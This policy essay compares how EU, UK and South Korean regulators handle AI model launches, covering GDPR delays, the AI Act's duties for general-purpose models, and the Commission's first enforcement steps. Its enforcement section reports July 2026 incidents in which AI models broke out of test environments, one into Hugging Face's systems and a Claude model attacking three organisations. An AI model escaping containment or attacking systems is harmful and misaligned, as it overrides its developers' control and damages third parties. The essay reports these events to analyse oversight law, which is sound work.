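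According to GovAI, images, audio and video seem to have faced higher barriers than text. A likely reason is that photographs often show people who did not post them, received no notice and have no account through which to object. Voice raises a separate problem under the AI Act, which bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools. CEPA reported uncertainty about whether Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature that could detect emotion in speech, was legal. OpenAI later launched it in Europe. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, paired each company with the law cited in its case: the AI Act for OpenAI, the GDPR for Meta and the Digital Markets Act for Apple. These pairings are consistent with GovAI's conclusion, since one late feature is weak evidence that the AI Act as a whole delays models.

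In 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, after the Irish Data Protection Commission raised concerns. The European Data Protection Board did not issue its opinion on AI models until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and was still consulting on web scraping in 2026.

### Meta's pause, its licences and its late assistant

Meta had the highest rate of delays among the four companies, and its dispute with the DPC, the Irish regulator, is the best documented. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC, its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Europe. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. In early June noyb, a privacy group in Vienna led by the activist Max Schrems, complained to 11 national authorities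 and urged them to stop the plan, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*.

On 14 June 2024 Meta announced that it would pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked it to wait on behalf of the other European authorities, but had issued no order. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024), a privacy executive at Meta, wrote that the company was confident its plans were legal and that the request was a step backwards for European innovation. Fratta also announced that Meta's chat assistant, Meta AI, would not launch in Europe for the time being, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience".

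The DPC had asked Meta to delay the training, but Meta itself decided to hold back the assistant. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced the launch of Meta AI in 41 European countries in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. The European version offered only chat, in six languages. Meta planned to begin training on European posts on 27 May, so it launched the assistant about two months before it could use the data it had described as essential. One innocent explanation is that the EDPB's opinion of December 2024, which also covered the deployment of models, may have reassured Meta about the launch itself.

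Meta and the regulator describe that opinion very differently. In Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), the company wrote that the EDPB had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". According to DPC (2025), the opinion set out general criteria for authorities to apply. Meta then reassessed its plan and, after the DPC made recommendations, accepted further changes:

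- clearer notices, sent again in 2025, and an easier objection form that worked inside the apps in every European country
- more time to object or to switch old posts from public to private
- removal of identifying details, filtering of the training data, and filters on what the model produces
- updated risk assessments, and a report to the DPC on how well the safeguards work

The regulator's account fits the sequence of events better, since a plan that already met every obligation would not have needed this list. Even so, Meta trains on European posts without asking for consent, which is what it cared about most, and its legal basis is legitimate interests, as it had proposed in 2024.

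These concessions are somewhat deeper than those OpenAI made in Italy, because a company has to filter data before training and cannot add the filtering to a finished model. Meta promised to leave out the posts of anyone who objected before training began, but a later objection has no effect on copies of a model whose weights Meta has already published.

In 2024, while the training dispute continued, Meta also announced that it would not release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, in the EU. A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. Meta's spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", a statement that Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* took from The Verge.

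Meta could not geoblock model files that anyone can copy, so it used the licence instead. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights to the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 contain the same clause, but it has no effect on at least one Llama 3.3 model. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the developer ptrdvn asked about the 70-billion-parameter version, and Meta's staff replied that it handles only text.

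The exclusion applies to developers but not users. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the multimodal models and sell it to Europeans, and engineers in its EU office may do the work. A company based in the EU may not build the same product, even if it is a subsidiary of an American company. A start-up in Paris therefore could not legally build a photo app on Llama 4, though people there could use an American one. The clause names only the European Union, so British developers kept their rights.

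The clause makes little sense as privacy protection, because Europeans' photographs pass through the model either way. It is easier to understand as a way for Meta to limit its liability, since the company that sells the app in Europe then answers to the regulator. Meta has not explained the clause this way.

The decision rule from the first section may explain why Meta withheld more than its competitors. Meta gives Llama away, so R, the profit it expects from European developers, is close to zero, and even a small chance of a fine outweighs it. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models and lose revenue while Europeans cannot buy them. The rule also fits GovAI's observation that delays fell as labs became more commercial. Meta AI falls in between because it is free but keeps people on platforms that sell advertising, and Meta eventually adapted it to Europe.

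### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in 2024 but delayed it on iPhones and iPads in Europe. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms. According to CEPA, the law requires Apple to let users choose other companies' AI services and to make its own features work with competing devices. Apple said that opening its systems in this way would endanger users' privacy and security, and asked the Commission how much access it had to give.

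The duty applies to Apple because Apple controls the phone, regardless of how anyone trained the model. Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in English months before iPhone users, and the Commission had brought the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's. The delay thus matched the law's scope, though this doesn't show whether Apple needed to wait. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025 with iOS 18.4.

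GovAI's dataset includes no Apple releases. Its finding that laws other than the GDPR caused few delays therefore covers four model developers and gives little information about companies that put AI into phones and operating systems.

### Whether companies delay to gain leverage

CEPA reported that many European policymakers believe companies slow their launches on purpose to undermine the new rules. The companies say they are being careful and point to the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act. They also lose money by waiting, since the EU has about 448 million people.

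Meta has done the most to invite the accusation that companies withhold products to weaken regulation. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter warning that Europe must modernise the GDPR or watch others build on technologies that Europeans cannot have. More than 50 companies signed it, including Ericsson and Spotify. In February 2025 Meta said it was ready to take complaints about European regulation directly to the US president, according to Jackson, and it later refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company lobbying to change a law benefits from visible examples of the law's drawbacks, so withholding a product can be in its interest even if it could comply cheaply, because doing so may lead to a weaker rule and lower costs in every later year.

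However, other facts are hard to explain this way. Anthropic delayed its Claude app in the EU but sold the same model to European developers from the first day, which seems unlikely if the delay was meant to put pressure on Brussels. Companies also had good reason to fear launching first. After the DPC took X to court, X agreed to permanently stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Delays also became rarer as regulators clarified the rules, as one would expect if companies had been waiting for clarity.

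GovAI's figures cannot settle the dispute, because researchers who rely on public sources will record a delay as regulatory even if the company exaggerated the legal risk. The label "regulatory" also covers delays where a rule clearly forbids a product, where a rule's meaning is uncertain, and where a company could have complied but preferred to complain. On the evidence, legal uncertainty explains most of the delays, and Meta exploited it. A company can be unsure of the law and still exploit that uncertainty, and Meta's exclusion of European developers from Llama went well beyond anything the DPC had asked for.

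Defenders of the rules argue that a delay is not a loss. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argued that when a company cannot guarantee that a product is legal, consumers miss nothing, because the product is not yet safe to sell. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, said products might come "one, two months, half a year later" so that Europe could be sure they did people good. Meta's assistant took three times as long as the half year she mentioned. Her argument is stronger for changes like the DPC's, which gave people more control over their posts, than for the long period Meta and the authorities spent waiting for an opinion.

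Taylor Wessing cites a report that Meta's vice president for content policy blamed European regulation for sometimes slowing the launch of "safety and integrity tools". John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to count delayed access as a drawback when they design AI rules. Markeviciute quotes him in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* and adds that the rules are stalling AI adoption in Europe, but GovAI measured when models became available, not how many firms and people then used them.

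By July 2026 the European Parliament was considering a proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, to make data rules more workable for AI developers. The companies that had delayed or withheld models had asked for such a change, but so had European firms with no models to withhold. It is unclear how much the delays contributed to the proposal.

### The same law under two regulators

Britain and the EU have very similar data protection laws, but the EU has a higher rate of delayed and withheld releases. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. Both regulators asked Meta to pause its training plan in June 2024, and their handling of the plan illustrates how these differences worked in practice.

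| Meta's plan to train on users' posts | UK | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who had to agree | One national regulator | The Irish DPC, after consulting the other authorities |
| Training resumes | Announced 13 September 2024 | Planned for 27 May 2025 |
| Length of the pause | Three months | More than eleven months |
| Changes by Meta | Simpler objection, longer time to object | The same, plus data filtering, output filters, new risk assessments and a report on safeguards |

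The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024) stated that it had not formally approved Meta's processing, that Meta was responsible for proving its compliance, and that it would monitor what happened. The ICO treated LinkedIn similarly. In *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), it described LinkedIn as having resumed its plans after responding to concerns, as Meta had, and left the company responsible for complying.

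The DPC could not move as fast because its decisions affect people in every member state. It also faced noyb's complaints to 11 authorities, any of which might have disagreed with it. In September 2024 it asked the EDPB for an opinion so that all the authorities would apply the same criteria, and the EDPB took three months to answer. Much of the EU's apparent strictness comes from the time many authorities need to agree. Companies then benefit from a single settlement that holds across the Union.

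Political instructions also differ. In January 2026 two British ministers asked the regulator to build on its earlier commitments to economic growth and publish a plan for AI innovation (ICO, 2026). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns the government that Britain has little room to act alone, because companies may leave the UK rather than meet requirements they do not already meet elsewhere. British regulators therefore have reason to keep the changes they request small.

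The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) credits its talks with companies for changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta (*We're influencing change to AI products and services*, 2026). In 2025 it began supervising eleven developers, chosen for their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data. By October 2026 ten of them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026). The eleventh, xAI, was under formal investigation over Grok. The ICO is still checking whether the other ten follow through.

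Critics think the regulator gave up too much. Open Rights Group, which published *ICO fails UK Meta users*, had asked it for a binding order against training on people's data without their opt-in consent. British users instead got a form for objecting, but users in the EU were not asked for opt-in consent either.

Enforcement style cannot explain all of the difference between 11% and 7%. GovAI lists language support among the non-regulatory causes of delay, and the EU has 24 official languages. Meta's licence clause also excluded only the EU, perhaps as much because of politics in Brussels as because of the DPC. British users got some products earlier partly because the ICO let companies go ahead before anyone had settled whether the training was legal. The ICO says current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with UK law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

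## The EU's rules for general-purpose models: a worldwide standard or a European file?

The GDPR delayed more models than any other law in GovAI's count, but it governs personal data, so a model can comply with it and still help hackers or escape its developer's control. The AI Act addresses those dangers directly. Of the twenty middle-power jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. If any middle power's rule changes how labs build models for everyone, it will probably be this one. But labs may instead build the same models as before and send the EU extra documents.

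### Duties for every model and for the most capable ones

The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a business that makes only minor changes to another company's model does not take on the developer's duties.

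Each developer, or "provider" in the Act's terms, has three main duties, which appear in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

- It documents the model, shows the documentation to regulators and gives businesses that build on the model the information they need.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

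A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one.

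*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the further duties that Article 55 places on providers of systemic-risk models. Providers must test a model adversarially, by trying to make it misbehave, and document the tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's list of risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

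These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market after that date, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus of 2026, which postponed other parts of the Act, left these duties unchanged.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how secure a server has to be. Independent experts wrote a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the copyright duty. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models.

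Under the safety chapter, a lab writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit risks, then a report on each model, and submits both to the AI Office. A lab that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a lab that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means and report to the AI Office how it intends to do so.

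| Position on the Code | Companies | How they show compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed all three chapters | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | By following the Code |
| Signed Safety and Security only | xAI | By following the Code on safety, by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Not on the Commission's list | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other large Chinese labs | By other means throughout |

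Meta said that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Its refusal to sign does not change its legal duties. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which asks for the most work on the model, but declined the chapters on disclosure and copyright, so it probably objected to revealing or restricting its training data rather than to safety testing.

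Several of the absent Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so if they ignored the Act, the Commission could act only against their apps and hosted services, just as Italy and South Korea could with DeepSeek.

### The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026

During the first year the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which AI Office staff discuss a lab's methods with the lab. These remain its preferred tool. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to do the following when a dialogue fails:

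- demand information and documents
- demand access to a model and evaluate it
- require the provider to reduce a risk
- require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it
- fine the provider

The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The fixed sum is the higher one only for developers with a turnover below 500 million euros. A lab with a turnover of 20 billion euros would risk a fine of up to 600 million. Under the Act's ban on nudification tools, where the ceiling is 7%, the same lab would risk up to 1.4 billion.

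The Commission's powers of access are more intrusive than its fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted two weeks before its powers began, lets it ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can demand every level of access that the lab's own employees have, and can make the lab switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. It may send outside experts after checking their ties to the company over at least the previous 12 months. It can also take interim measures before opening a formal case. If it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the European market while it investigates. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply.

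Few regulators have powers like these over a foreign lab, but the Commission has a small staff to use them. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Enforcement up to early December 2026

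The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw the requests from the companies' side.

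Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies that received the request. She told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission asked how labs prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying.

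The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. In an independent count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries five days after enforcement began and judged that about 20 models lacked one. It left out older models, whose deadline is in 2027.

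The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that has pressed for fuller disclosure, graded the 38 summaries it assessed mostly C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. Many providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. No provider listed the web domains it had crawled, which the template calls for. Among the large Chinese developers, only MiniMax had published a summary. The group's count of missing summaries depends partly on its reading of the law. It counted the summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as missing although the sister model Luna had one, but conceded that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary if Sol was built on Luna.

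Events in July made safety more urgent than copyright. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. At a briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

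Both labs gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen said on 9 October that the Commission was asking, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That day the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor what models do.

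In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests and was studying the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

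In its first four months, the Commission used only the mildest of its powers. It has moved more slowly than Italy did against ChatGPT, but the Garante had a narrow complaint about notices and legal bases, while the Commission has to establish what happened inside two American companies. The Commission's actions so far don't settle whether Europe will give way to Washington, as Leicht expects, or whether market access gives the EU real power, as others think. Answering an information request costs a lab little, so the test will come when the Commission orders something expensive.

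Enforcement could also make labs hold models back from Europe. GovAI's count of late releases stops too early to show this, and Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the labs' models are available in the EU. Meta has the strongest record of withholding models, and it faces the Act without the legal certainty that the Code gives its competitors. But it began excluding Europeans from its multimodal Llama models in 2024, before any of the duties for general-purpose models applied. A similar exclusion for a newer model would therefore not by itself be evidence that the Act caused it.

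### Whether labs can comply in Europe alone

Siegmann and Anderljung left open whether EU rules for general-purpose models would spread, because they thought it depended on how much a lab could do after training. Schwab and colleagues summarise two later arguments that reach opposite conclusions.

Christoph (2026) argues that companies can limit their compliance with the AI Act to Europe more easily than they could with the GDPR. The GDPR made companies rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and they then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. Under the AI Act, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers whatever their own law requires. Keeping two sets of documents adds little cost because the expensive part, training the model, is already done.

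Iradukunda (2025) argues that a lab that signs the Code ends up applying it everywhere, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to the products built around it, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Both arguments describe some of the duties correctly. What a lab can confine to Europe depends on what it has to do.

| Duty | What the lab does | Can it do this for Europe alone? |
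| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation and training summary | Writes documents | Yes, at little cost |
| Incident reporting | Informs the AI Office | Yes |
| Monitoring and filtering of use | Runs software around the model | Yes, by the user's location |
| Evaluation | Tests the model | Not in any useful sense, since the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Changes the weights | Only by maintaining a second version |
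| Security of the weights | Restricts access to servers and files | No, since a thief needs only one copy |

The decision rule from the first section gives the same division. For a document, D, the cost of keeping two versions, is close to zero, while L, the loss from applying the rule everywhere, can be large because a detailed list of training sources would help people who want to sue. A lab therefore does best with a European file. For security, D is large because a lab would have to run two sets of servers, and L is close to zero because it would gain nothing from leaving one of them unprotected. Training a model to refuse requests falls between the two. A second version is expensive, but refusals that satisfy EU regulators may annoy customers elsewhere, such as security researchers who need help studying malicious code. A lab could train one cautious model and relax its refusals for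 vetted customers.

However, part of the file is public worldwide. The Act requires labs to publish a summary of their training data, so a novelist in New York can read it too. That may partly explain why the summaries are so vague.

Christoph's comparison with the GDPR also overstates that law's influence outside Europe. OpenAI and Meta made concessions to European privacy regulators but largely limited them to Europe. For language models, privacy compliance has been about as easy to separate by region as Christoph expects AI Act compliance to be.

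The two arguments are closer on frontier models than they first appear. Christoph makes an exception for these models because the duty to reduce risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. The EU could then influence practice worldwide, but only if it specified its requirements early enough for labs to build them in. This condition is hard for the EU to meet. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the leading labs had already promised to write safety frameworks. The commitments that 20 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 contained the basic elements. A de facto Brussels effect requires the EU's rule to have changed something, but a lab that applies the Code worldwide may be doing largely what it would have done anyway.

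### Brussels or California

American state law makes it even harder to attribute developers' safety practices to the EU's rules. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also requires large frontier developers to have a safety framework. CSIS compared nine texts, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' S.B. 315 and the Code's safety chapter, and found that all of them call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce risks and some publication of the framework.

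| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, smaller ones by designation | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety framework | Submitted to the AI Office | Published |
| Harms | Include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Catastrophes, with high thresholds for deaths or damage |
| Use inside the lab | Disputed | Covered |
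| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The entries on SB 53's fines and its treatment of internal use come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so if a lab writes one document for both regulators, a promise made to satisfy the Code could become enforceable in California, at least where it concerns the catastrophes SB 53 covers.

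This overlap makes it hard to tell from a published framework which law produced it, because a lab operating under both has to cover biological weapons and cyberattacks either way. The differences between the laws are more informative. Harmful manipulation is on the EU's list of systemic risks, while the American bills cover only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most of the bills, loss of control. In September 2025, weeks after Google signed the Code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which does not distinguish between countries. The timing suggests that the Code had some influence, but DeepMind had studied manipulation for years and presented the change as its own.

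Other documents focus less on Europe. Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules in 2025, while American states were debating their bills, and wrote that lawmakers could apply it at the federal, state or international level. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. He asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Constantin notes that he never mentioned Europe, although she thinks much of what he described had been law there for a year. She overstates the overlap, because the AI Act does not require outside evaluations, as CSIS points out, whereas Illinois does.

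The training summaries are the clearest example of documents that exist because of the EU, since the safety laws that CSIS compared require nothing equivalent. Labs evidently consider them a European formality. OpenAI put its summary on a help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the AI Accountability Lab found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral only after a long manual search.

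On the evidence so far, the EU's rules on data and copyright have produced a European file rather than a worldwide standard. On safety, the EU has given legal force to practices that labs had begun to adopt for several reasons, and has slightly widened the list of risks. That legal force may still matter, because an American lab could drop a voluntary promise at any time but now risks a fine in Europe if it drops one that the Act requires. But in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

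### Models that stay inside the lab

The July incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers *internal deployment*, a lab's use of its own models, and the Act is unclear on this. Labs use their best models internally to write code and carry out research, sometimes for months before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. If the Act does not cover this use, a lab can avoid the EU's safety duties for its most dangerous model by not selling it.

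The argument that the Act does apply rests on the phrase "placing on the market", because a provider's duties depend on it. The phrase means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include an API, a downloadable file, a chatbot and some uses in internal processes. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, or produces its training data, is arguably essential to that product. On this reading, the lab has placed the internal model on the market even though no customer has used it.

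Opponents can reply that "making available" normally means giving something to another person, and that a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot extend it. They can also cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which poorly describes a model's accidental escape. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

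Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in said an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role". She argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act's scope, and that the issue will grow as labs use AI to develop its successors. The lawyers Euronews consulted thought the Act's research exemption covered testing, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

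The Commission may not need to show that the AI Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell systemic-risk models in Europe and, according to PPC Land, must assess and reduce those models' risks throughout their life cycle. If a model already on the market took part in a break-in, or was tested in the same weak environment before its release, the Commission could base a case on that model. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. This gives the route some support because it suggests that the company did not regard the episode as wholly outside the law, although it may only have been cautious.

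California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so for now it applies more clearly to an unreleased model than the EU's rules do. However, SB 53 mainly requires a developer to describe its precautions and follow them, whereas the Commission can inspect a lab's systems and demand changes. A lab could comply with a European order to relabel or filter its chatbot by offering a regional variant, but that would not work for an order to improve its test environments, because a model that escapes from one can attack a computer in any country.

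## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the force of national AI laws outside the EU

Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea have their own laws that place binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets safety duties for the largest models, requires labels on AI-generated content and requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Its fines are tiny, however, so it is a good test of whether a country can influence a lab without large penalties.

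### What the Act requires

The Act applies to conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or Korean users. Lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that this covers a company with no office or server in Korea if it offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users. As in the EU, the duty to comply depends on where the users are.

The duties fall on "AI business operators", a category that includes companies selling products built on another company's model. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (Lee Kwang-wook, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that runs its customer-service chatbot on an outside language model. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents does not become an operator for that reason alone.

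The Act requires operators to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI. They must also label what it generates with a mark that either people or machines can detect, and give a clearer notice when sounds, images or videos could pass for real. These duties do not apply where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal. The EU's equivalent duties began on 2 August 2026, more than six months after South Korea's. Labelling costs a lab little, since it can reuse the same tool in other countries.

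The Act sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for example by deciding on loans, jobs or medical care. It is still unclear which systems count. The lawyer Kang Ji-won said in a seminar talk that a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and therefore has no duties (reported in Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). The EU has a similar problem with models that labs use only internally.

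Article 32 contains the safety duties for the most advanced models. An operator must identify, assess and reduce risks during development and operation, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the minister of science and ICT. According to Kim Dong-won's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), the article covers only systems that meet all of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations
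- the system uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The EU presumes systemic risk based on training compute alone, once it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a lab that exceeds it can still dispute whether its model meets the other two conditions.

According to Schwab and colleagues, no Korean company had trained a model that large by July 2026, so in practice Article 32 applies only to foreign labs. Korean companies avoid its requirements, but the ministry has to get its safety reports from companies whose engineers and records are abroad.

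The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so companies could expect to pay none before January 2027.

### The domestic representative

Korean telecoms and privacy laws already required some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, a local person or firm that answers to the regulator on their behalf. The AI Basic Act extends the idea to AI companies that have no address or place of business in Korea. Lee Su-kyung lists four tests, any one of which is enough:

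- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine under one provision of the Act

The ministry converts foreign revenue at the year's average exchange rate, so a change in the value of the won can change whether the rule applies to a company.

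The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of the safety measures under Article 32, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the company's safety measures for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The representative need not be Korean but must be able to communicate with users and officials in Korean. The company must register the representative's contact details with the ministry and publish them online. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the company as the offender.

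A company that appoints nobody faces a fine of 20 million won. Korean fines usually rise with each violation, but this one is the same for the first, second and third. Lee Su-kyung considers this strict because a company gets no lighter penalty for a first offence.

### Who has registered

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, only Anthropic had both appointed and registered a representative. Google had applied, and the ministry was waiting for it to complete its application. OpenAI had not finished registering. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐*, reported this and the ministry's plan to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year, ask them why they were late and urge them to register. No newer count seems to have appeared.

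People in the industry told Lee Na-yeon that the companies were already discussing the Act with officials through other channels and saw no urgency. Some may also have been waiting for the rule to change. In May, Cho In-chul of the governing Democratic Party and other legislators introduced a bill that would require companies to choose their Korean subsidiary first when naming a representative, and to keep a contact available at all times. A government agency has commissioned a study on how to define the representative's work more precisely.

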